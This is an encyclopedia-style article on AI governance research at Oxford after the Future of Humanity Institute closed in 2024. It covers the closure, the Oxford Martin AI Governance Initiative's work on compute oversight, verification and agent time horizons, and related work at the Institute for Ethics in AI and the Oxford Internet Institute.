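# AI governance research at Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute closed (2024–2025)

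## How the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and what Oxford already had

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford studied large-scale risks and the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. FHI produced much of the early academic work on AI risk and much of the early work on AI governance, which is the study and design of the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that steer how people develop and use AI. By the time FHI closed, its AI governance team had left the university, and other groups in Oxford were working on related questions.

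FHI began with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. The gift also set up what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research programmes across the university's departments. FHI's share paid for a few people for three years. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period, and about 40 staff at the peak just before the pandemic. Most of that growth followed Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that AI far more capable than people could escape human control. Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, where FHI had its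 administrative home.

### The AI governance work

The Future of Humanity Institute's own list of its AI governance papers starts in 2013 with *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Carl Shulman and Bostrom. The paper uses game theory to model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. If the winner takes everything, a careful team that comes second gains nothing from its care, so every team has a reason to cut corners. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. Less obviously, it also grows as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

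The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. According to Sandberg, the reasoning was that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting companies and states to use it was a separate problem. Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* followed in 2018, and Sandberg writes that with the programme and the agenda, "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". The agenda divided the field's questions into the technical landscape (what AI can do and where it is heading), the politics of AI among states, firms and publics, and ideal governance (what institutions people should aim for).

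*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2018, grew out of an FHI workshop the year before. Miles Brundage was its first author, and many of his co-authors worked outside FHI. The paper examined how criminals, states and others could use AI to attack computer systems, people and property, and political life. FHI had previously focused mostly on AI systems that cause harm without human malice. The programme's other work was closer to policy analysis than the racing model had been. Jeffrey Ding reported on China's AI capabilities in 2018, and in 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a mechanism for sharing the gains from advanced AI widely. Dafoe's group became the largest team in FHI.

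### What a host faculty controls

FHI could raise money and choose its own research topics, but it could do little with either unless the Faculty of Philosophy processed the paperwork. The following details come from FHI's side. Members of the faculty sat on appointment panels, and in the early years this pushed FHI towards candidates whose work philosophers would recognise. Sandberg says senior hires from other disciplines were nearly impossible to arrange, a problem for an institute where most of the researchers eventually were not philosophers. University rules set the pay. Grants went into an account within the faculty. One FHI administrator counted 308 emails to get a single small grant paid in after both the funder and the university had approved it, and staff called that amount of effort "the Oxford".

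Some grants never arrived. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI during the first wave, was offered philanthropic money to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. The expansion did not happen. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter that draws on interviews with former staff, reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to spend it on outside software engineers.

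FHI had also made itself fragile by depending on short contracts. Because it is almost impossible for Oxford to dismiss people, FHI hired researchers for two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. This let Bostrom take risks on unusual candidates, but FHI needed a steady supply of new people just to stay the same size, so a hiring ban would shrink it even if nobody was dismissed. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg admits that the turnover "really bit us once we could not hire".

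### From the freeze to the closure

The ban began in late 2020 and covered both hiring and fundraising. According to Sandberg and FHI's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy imposed it, while Ough attributes it to the university. Negotiations occasionally eased the ban. FHI was not short of money at this point, since a large part of the £13.3 million grant was unspent and would remain so.

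In 2021 Dafoe's programme left the university and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly to this.

In August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned. He was a mathematician who had built FHI's Research Scholars Programme, a two-year scheme for young researchers. He sent his resignation letter to Bostrom, the staff and some outside allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone but serious in content. It praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that he delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university.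 Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning and "set us back administratively by about a year".

During the pandemic, FHI had moved from Littlegate House, in the centre of Oxford, to Trajan House, a converted school building on Mill Street. It shared the building with several non-profits, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the main organisations in the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The move made intellectual sense because they had made existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential) a priority. It probably did not help FHI's relations with the faculty. By June 2022, when the operations manager Tanya Singh left, FHI's headcount had dropped back to its 2017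 level. The faculty replaced her with an administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

That summer many people in Trajan House, including FHI staff, were travelling to and from the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning very large gifts to fund work on the long-term future. His business collapsed in November 2022 amid fraud. The promised money was lost, and the scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and the institutions close to it. Nothing in the public record connects the scandal to the university's decision about FHI.

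On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to an internet mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had learned that a critic had found it and was likely to make it public. In it he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the message in *Apology for an Old Email*, but added that he would leave to others the question of whether genes play any part in differences between groups. That passage drew further criticism, including from people in his own field. The university condemned the views "in the strongest terms possible", opened an inquiry and suspended him.

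During the suspension, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. Ough was told that staff who asked the university about the institute's future got no answer because that was a matter for the director. The inquiry ended in August 2023 in Bostrom's favour, and he went back to work. According to the excerpt he later added to his apology, the university told him "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepted the apology as sincere.

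Senior staff looked for a way out throughout these years. They discussed hiring a chief executive to handle management while Bostrom continued to lead research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university altogether. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and the talks with Physics failed. Ough reports that some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of blocking the transfer.

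In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House, told him about it and asked for the computer back. Sandberg's final report came out on 12 April, and FHI closed on 16 April.

### Competing explanations

Former FHI staff mostly blame the faculty's bureaucracy. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation", and every former staff member who spoke to Ough for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), an earlier magazine article, believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle their work. They experienced the delays first-hand, and the stories of the 308 emails and the lost forecasting grant are specific enough to take seriously. Their evidence about the faculty's motives is much weaker, because none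 of them has produced a document or named an official to show that anyone set out to throttle FHI.

A milder version of the same account doesn't assume ill will. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Sandberg's personal post compares Oxford to a coral reef, full of crannies where odd fish can live, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole.

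Other former staff put more of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior administrator there, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough lists petty offences: using Gmail instead of the university's email, travelling without risk assessments, and forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card, which the faculty went on paying for. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and said that it overrode signs of trouble. The harshest account, an anonymous 2023 post titled *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, claims that Bostrom's micromanagement had driven out between five and ten administrators in a decade. It also claims that the faculty meant the hiring freeze to last until FHI had sorted out its administrative problems. If that is true, the freeze was a conditional sanction, and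 FHI failed to meet the condition for more than three years, but the faculty has never confirmed it.

The best evidence on this side comes from Sandberg, who had reason to defend the institute. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Under the heading "Where we failed", he writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the faculty. He adds that FHI made serious missteps several times because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message, and that it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. His account closely matches Cotton-Barratt's letter, except that Cotton-Barratt blames the director and Sandberg blames the institute as a whole.

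Defenders of the faculty can also point to the Global Priorities Institute, another young Oxford institute with a big-picture agenda, which sat in the same faculty and outlived FHI. It shows that the faculty could house such work, but it is weaker evidence on whether better diplomacy would have saved FHI, because it kept much closer to conventional academic philosophy.

The university has said very little about the closure. Its three-sentence statement, which the Oxford Times printed in full, says that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", that it decided to close FHI after doing so, and that it recognises FHI's contribution to a field in which researchers elsewhere in Oxford are likely to keep working. In a second version, quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, the university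 calls the decision "difficult" and thanks the research team. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the first statement in reply. Bostrom says officials told him privately that Oxford lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

The bandwidth explanation is plausible. Sandberg attributes the unspent Open Philanthropy money partly to the faculty's limited capacity to process hires, and FHI had by then outgrown the faculty that housed it. The dates also support this explanation. The freeze began about two years before Bankman-Fried's fall and the row over the email, so neither can have caused it, though either could have made the faculty less willing to lift it. It is still unclear why the faculty froze hiring and fundraising, what FHI would have had to do to end the freeze,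 and why closing FHI was better than moving it to another department. The philosophy news site Daily Nous noted in the week of the closure that the reasons for the freeze were not public (*The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, 2024), and the university has not given them in its statements since.

### What Oxford had on 16 April 2024

- 2001: The Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the university's social science department for the study of the internet and digital technology, opened that year.
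- 2019: Oxford announced the Institute for Ethics in AI, which belongs to the same Faculty of Philosophy that had housed FHI.
- 2021: GovAI left the university that year, and in April 2024 it still had its base in the city.
- Early 2024: The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a programme of the Oxford Martin School, was already active before FHI closed.

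## The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

Of the groups still in Oxford when FHI closed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) worked on the subjects closest to those of Dafoe's old programme. Robert Trager and Maike Osborne co-direct it. Trager, a political scientist who previously taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, also leads GovAI's work on international governance. Osborne, whom older pages list as Michael, is a professor of machine learning. The Oxford Martin School credits Osborne and Carl-Benedikt Frey with an earlier prediction that almost half of jobs were at risk of automation.

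AIGI has its offices in the Martin School, and the doctoral students it supports are in the Department of Engineering Science or the Department of Computer Science. It is therefore outside the Faculty of Philosophy, which had processed FHI's hires and grants.

### Staff, money and students

Toby Ord came to AIGI from FHI. He is a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement and wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. By May 2025 he was publishing as an AIGI researcher. Fazl Barez, who works on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), joined as a senior postdoctoral fellow in early 2025. He now leads AIGI's technical work.

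Most of AIGI's growth since then has been in technical AI governance, which covers technical analysis and tools that support AI governance, such as ways to test models or check compliance with a rule. In March 2025, less than a year after FHI closed, its biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years to create a programme in this area at Oxford. The sum was just under a third of FHI's 2018 grant. Good Ventures' grant record, *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, lists postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty as the people the programme should support.

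AIGI runs the programme with Engineering Science. Seven DPhil students started in autumn 2025: Mauricio Baker, Michael Chen, Sergey Ichtchenko, Lucas Irwin, Avi Semler, Chandler Smith and Evžen Wybitul. According to AIGI's *Why TAIG*, each student has one technical supervisor and one in governance, policy or law. Some apply directly with a research proposal. Others enter through an existing doctoral centre in autonomous systems and spend their first year on technical courses. Two postdoctoral researchers, Rivka Mitchell and Isaac Friend, arrived at about the same time from mathematics and quantum information.

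In April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) listed nine core staff and about 50 students, affiliates and visiting fellows, most of whom have their main jobs elsewhere. Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, was one of the visiting fellows. AIGI employs far fewer people than FHI did at its peak.

Like FHI, AIGI relies on short contracts. In spring 2026 it advertised a two-year postdoctoral post. The University of Oxford's *Programme Officer* (2026), an advert from September, offers a three-year AIGI-funded post in Engineering Science. Its duties include grant proposals and "University Processes", the kind of help FHI never had enough of. But a hiring freeze would shrink AIGI's core staff within a few years, much as one shrank FHI's.

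The 2026 output extends well beyond the technical programme. Matthew Sharp led a paper on "agentic inequality" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which argues that people could fall behind because they have no AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), because theirs is worse, or because others can run many at once. The Oxford Martin School's *AI agents could give everyone a lawyer, an accountant and a negotiator* (2026) describes an experiment, cited in the paper, in which AI agents haggled over real products. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Other 2026 papers cover taxes on AI use, risk management and a design for several countries to develop advanced AI together.

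### Checking what AI developers do

The technical programme grew out of a 2024 paper by researchers at AIGI, GovAI, Stanford and many other institutions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defined technical AI governance and categorised its unsolved problems. Ben Bucknall worked on the paper while at GovAI and later became a DPhil student at AIGI.

The taxonomy has two dimensions. One lists what a regulator or outside expert needs to be able to do:

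- **Assessment:** evaluate an AI system and its effects on society.
- **Access:** get at models, data and other information without unacceptable harm to privacy or trade secrets.
- **Verification:** check whether a developer's claims are true.
- **Security:** protect models, chips and data from theft and tampering.
- **Operationalisation:** turn a principle or a legal requirement into a concrete procedure or standard.
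- **Ecosystem monitoring:** follow how AI development and its effects change over time.

The other dimension lists what these abilities apply to: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The first four abilities combine with each of these targets, and the last two apply across all of them. Verification problems, for instance, include proving what data a model was or was not trained on and confirming where a chip is and what it is being used for.

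The paper describes its catalogue of problems as incomplete and offers it to technical researchers and funders who want to contribute. AIGI has used it for this purpose. AIMS CDT's *Fully funded 4 year doctoral studentship*, an advert for one of the joint places, lists the paper as a reference for applicants.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) takes up one part of this map. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them from cloud companies. The paper proposes that governments regulate AI partly through these companies, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. It gives computing providers four roles:

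- **Securers** protect the models and infrastructure in their data centres from theft and sabotage.
- **Record keepers** store information about large customers and their computing use, which governments can ask to see.
- **Verifiers** check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it has declared.
- **Enforcers** limit or cut off service when a customer breaks the rules.

The proposal relies mainly on information that providers already hold, including who pays, how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so that they don't have to read customers' code or data. A provider can estimate the size of a job by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the scale of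 a frontier training run. Patterns in how the chips exchange data and draw power can help show whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one.

Oversight by compute providers would work best when a customer rents all its chips from one company. Customers could evade it by splitting a job between providers or moving it to a country without such rules. A developer that owns its data centres would be checking on itself, so regulators would need another way to monitor it. The paper's case study was a 2023 US executive order that had started to impose record-keeping duties on providers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

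Governments find it harder to check on a data centre when it belongs to a rival state. If one state halts a large training run and the other secretly carries on, the first falls behind, so neither has much reason to stop unless it can check on the other. Ben Harack, a DPhil student affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), led a 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. According to the *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), the report analyses how states could verify each of several agreements they might make. Its premise is that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on how well each state can tell whether the others are complying.

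A separate report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), draws on 18 expert interviews to describe how such checks might work in practice, using six layers of verification. One layer consists of security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Several layers are safer than one because a state would have to defeat all of them. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. The assumption of independence is weak, however, because a government that controls the site, the chips and the staff could attack several layers together.

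The July report acknowledges that researchers have done little to work out how to combine the many proposed mechanisms without creating new weaknesses, that they have barely examined many questions of implementation, and that much of the equipment does not exist yet. The scheme also covers only large-scale work, so it would not catch dangerous development that needs few chips.

### Ord's half-life for AI agents

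Ord has spent much of his time at AIGI studying how AI capabilities grow. His half-life model starts from data collected by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. It defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and reports that this horizon was doubling about every seven months.

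Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested as a simple explanation that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% time horizon, *h*, as its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* would be 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

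An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of finishing a two-hour task, because it has to get through two one-hour stretches. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). This equals 0.8 when *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322 *h*, which is about 19 minutes for this agent. For 99% reliability the limit is 52 seconds.

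Ord's proposed explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any subtask fails the whole task. If so, agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. Humans may be better at it. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord warned that this difference could also come from mixing people of different ability, and that he did not know whether the model would hold for other kinds of task.

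The model had trouble with the 80% figure from the start. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. Gus Hamilton then fitted a curve with a second parameter, *k*, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. At *k* = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton's estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6, all of them below 1, and the human figure was about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The change matters most far from the 50% mark, as a comparison for the same one-hour agent shows:

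| | Constant failure rate | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task at 80% reliability | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% reliability | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

Ord may have conceded too much, because a falling curve can appear even if the failure rate within every task is constant. The agent fails early on hard tasks, so the long tasks it still completes are mostly easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve like METR's cannot rule it out.

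Zhao gets around this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice in a row should be as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. In the newer of METR's two data releases, succeeding twice was only as hard for a typical model as succeeding once on a task about 1.6 times as long. If anything, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. But the result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and it is weaker when Zhao uses only tasks that humans were timed on, so whether the failure rate changes during a task remains unclear. Across a whole set of tasks, the half-life formula is a fair rough guide near 50% success, but a poor one at the 99% reliability that a lot of useful work needs.

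### Did scaling plateau?

In a second group of essays, Ord asked how long AI companies could keep improving their models by using more computing power. The companies first scaled up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. From 2024 they added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for right answers. They also let models generate more reasoning before answering.

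In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare reinforcement learning with letting a model think for longer. Letting a model think 100 times longer typically raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from about 20% to 80%. The same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times more training. This was still cheap for companies because they had started with so little reinforcement learning that a tenfold increase might raise the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI appeared to have reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". AIGI's autumn newsletter said more broadly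 that this second wave of scaling may soon plateau.

Thirteen months later, METR's results showed no sign of a plateau. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half the figure Ord had used. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

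These figures are strong evidence against a general plateau. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score, and METR's time horizons measure performance on such tasks, so a slowdown should have been easy to see there. The figures are weaker evidence against Ord's narrower argument about cost, because they do not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, longer thinking, better methods or more pre-training. Ord expected longer thinking to keep improving results, but users would have to pay for it each time they used a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that Ord had little data on reinforcement learning.

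Progress was more uneven on work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Policy work

AIGI's clearest contribution to policymaking has been in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out how they can show they comply. Marta Ziosi, then a postdoctoral researcher at AIGI, was one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting. During the drafting, AIGI researchers compared the safety and security commitments in the third draft with what leading companies already said they did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

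Ziosi now leads AIGI's work on best practices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which has 29 authors, covers the questions that remain. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another vice-chair, became a visiting fellow at AIGI in early 2025, but he was a doctoral student at Cambridge, so his role is weak evidence of Oxford's influence.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024) reports that two affiliates went to work for public bodies. Claire Dennis joined the UK AI Safety Institute to lead strategy for the International AI Safety Report, and Leonie Koessler joined the European AI Office as a seconded expert.

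AIGI has had less visible success with the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its early 2025 report *The Future of the AI Summit Series* urged governments to keep the summits focused on advanced AI, with one track for high-stakes safety and governance and a second for broader public-interest issues. Henry de Zoete, a co-author who had run the UK's AI policy as the prime minister's adviser, also wanted a summit every six months, but the next one after Paris in February 2025 was in India in 2026. AIGI did hold a closed-door meeting in New Delhi beforehand, which the Indian government designated an official pre-summit event.

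The dialogues with China involve companies and research institutions more than governments. In 2024 AIGI and Yale Law School brought together representatives of US, British and Chinese technology companies to discuss regulation of foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built. In February 2025 AIGI published a report on AI safety as a global public good with Tsinghua University, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The same three partners and the Oxford China Policy Lab joined AIGI in July for a workshop in Shanghai on early warnings of AI disasters and emergency responses to them.

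For another project, researchers reviewed more than 40 US and Chinese policy and company documents to find topics both sides could discuss. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025) says they left out topics that were too sensitive or tied to existing tensions. Leaving these out makes talks easier to start but may exclude the disputes that matter most. The record covers who met and what they discussed, but contains no evidence that either government changed a policy as a result.

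The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) credits AIGI with "shaping global AI governance debates" and "translating research into regulation". The second claim has some support, because Ziosi helped to lead the drafting of a code that major companies signed. However, her role doesn't show which parts of the code came from AIGI's research, and the secondments show that public bodies wanted AIGI's people, not that they adopted its proposals. AIGI has mostly offered attendance figures and compliments as evidence of its events' effect. According to the autumn newsletter, Lucilla Sioli, head of the EU AI Office, "reportedly" called an AIGI workshop the highlight of her trip to Vancouver.

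## The Institute for Ethics in AI and the Oxford Internet Institute

The faculty that housed FHI still has an AI research group, the Institute for Ethics in AI. The institute's philosophers, lawyers and social scientists study the ethical problems AI raises, including how to regulate it. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) relies more on experiments and data.

### Permanent posts in the Faculty of Philosophy

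The Institute for Ethics in AI exists because Stephen Schwarzman, a US financier, gave Oxford £150 million in 2019. According to the institute, his gifts have since grown to £185 million. The money was mainly for a building for almost all of Oxford's humanities departments, so the total doesn't indicate the institute's own budget.

John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, became director of the Institute for Ethics in AI in October 2020. Two years later, in *Interview with John Tasioulas* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he said the institute's members were "not reliant upon soft money", meaning short-term grants, because they held established university posts. He thought this left them free to follow the questions that gripped them. He also thought it meant Oxford's other philosophers would accept them as peers instead of seeing them as engaged in "parallel play".

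A hiring freeze like FHI's would shrink a group of professors much more slowly than a group of researchers on two- or three-year contracts. Given Tasioulas's point about peers, secure posts might also have improved FHI's poor standing in the faculty. But permanent posts are slow to fill, and two years after Tasioulas arrived, the institute had filled only three of the five it planned. Permanent appointments also make it harder for a university to switch to a different subject later.

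Tasioulas also wanted a different kind of research and warned against "philosophical speculations that escape the orbit of the feasible", a phrase critics could have applied to much of FHI's work. Some of FHI's questions are still studied at the institute, where Emma Curran, a lecturer, works on the ethics of risk and on what people owe to those who will live in the far future.

### New programmes and a new director

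On 13 May 2024, less than four weeks after FHI closed, the Faculty of Philosophy advertised on PhilJobs (*Director of Research*) for someone to lead a five-year Accelerator Fellowship Programme in ethics, AI and governance. The director would need to be able to recruit fellows to work on the legal and political problems of regulating AI across many countries. The faculty's objections to FHI did not extend to AI governance as a subject. But the director's post was for a fixed term, so the programme lacks the security that Tasioulas had praised.

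Caroline Green, who studies AI in health and social care, now leads the programme. Its early work dealt with everyday policy questions. In March 2025, an Oxford project on generative AI in social care brought 150 people to a summit, and Green led the white paper that followed. In May, the programme ran a workshop in Westminster on AI, copyright and the origins of creative work.

The institute also gained a Human-Centered AI Lab in September 2024. The lab's director, the philosopher Philipp Koralus, wants philosophers and programmers to turn concepts such as reason and autonomy into open-source software. The Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, funds the lab, and Koralus's professorship is named after McCord. Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* reports that Cosmos opposes "controlling people from the top down" and wants AI to expand human freedom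 "from the bottom up". This position is political as well as philosophical, and it is in slight tension with a fellowship programme about regulation.

In 2025 the whole institute moved into the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. That November Oxford made Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who helped found the institute, chair of AI@Oxford Research. He is a focal point for the university's large outside partnerships in AI and helps prepare its major funding bids.

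Tasioulas was still director in May 2024. Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who had previously directed research at the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council, later took over for a 12-month interim term, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. DLD, which organised a January 2026 conference in Munich, still called him interim director in *Edward Harcourt*. By August the institute's *Institute team* listed him simply as director. It also listed five professors and associate professors, one of them shared with the OII, and six postdoctoral fellows.

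### A human rights law for AI

Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and a senior fellow on the accelerator programme, works on how human rights law should apply to AI. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted solely to the human rights effects of AI. The institute held a summit on AI and human rights the day before the vote-free adoption, too late to have much influence on the text.

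The case for AI-specific standards starts from treaties that most states have joined. These protect privacy, free expression and participation in public affairs, but they are decades older than software that can profile millions of people. States therefore need to spell out what the old rights require of those who build and use AI. The resolution goes some way towards this by calling for transparency, meaningful human oversight and effective remedies, and for companies and states to assess how their systems could affect people's rights. Shany welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways.

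One objection to a new instrument is that international law already covers the design and use of AI, as the resolution itself reaffirms. If privacy law already binds a government that scans faces in the street, a new instrument may add little. Negotiating one could also give states a chance to weaken duties they have accepted. But a general right to privacy is hard to enforce against a system that neither the victim nor the court can inspect, and a specific duty to explain decisions would help with that. Enforcement is the more serious difficulty. Human Rights Council resolutions are not legally binding, and this one calls on states to take account of national contexts and capacities, which leaves them much discretion. It also does little to address the verification problem that AIGI's researchers study.

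Other 2026 posts on the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog* discuss Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, sexual abuse through chatbots, and what theology can offer AI ethics.

### The Oxford Internet Institute: testing the tests

The OII's governance researchers start with existing laws and harms they can document. Brent Mittelstadt, who coordinates its Governance of Emerging Technologies programme, describes the method in the University of Oxford's *Is AI safe?* Researchers ask what the law requires, whether that is ethically enough, and what is technically possible. Mittelstadt thinks governance happens where these three questions meet.

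Regulators who want to apply this to AI models need tests they can trust. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the benchmarks researchers use to compare language models have construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model might pass a medical exam, for example, without being able to do most of what a doctor does.

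The team began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many reused questions from exams or older benchmarks. Reuse can subtly distort the results. For example, questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

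Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gets 84 out of 100 questions right and another gets 80. If the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the first model may be no better than the second.

The review's exact percentages deserve some caution, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out newer work such as METR's time horizons. The main finding still matters for regulators. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments that use "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". If a benchmark measures the wrong thing, a company can pass it and a regulator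 will learn very little. In a checklist, the team recommends that developers define what they are measuring, sample questions properly and report uncertainty.

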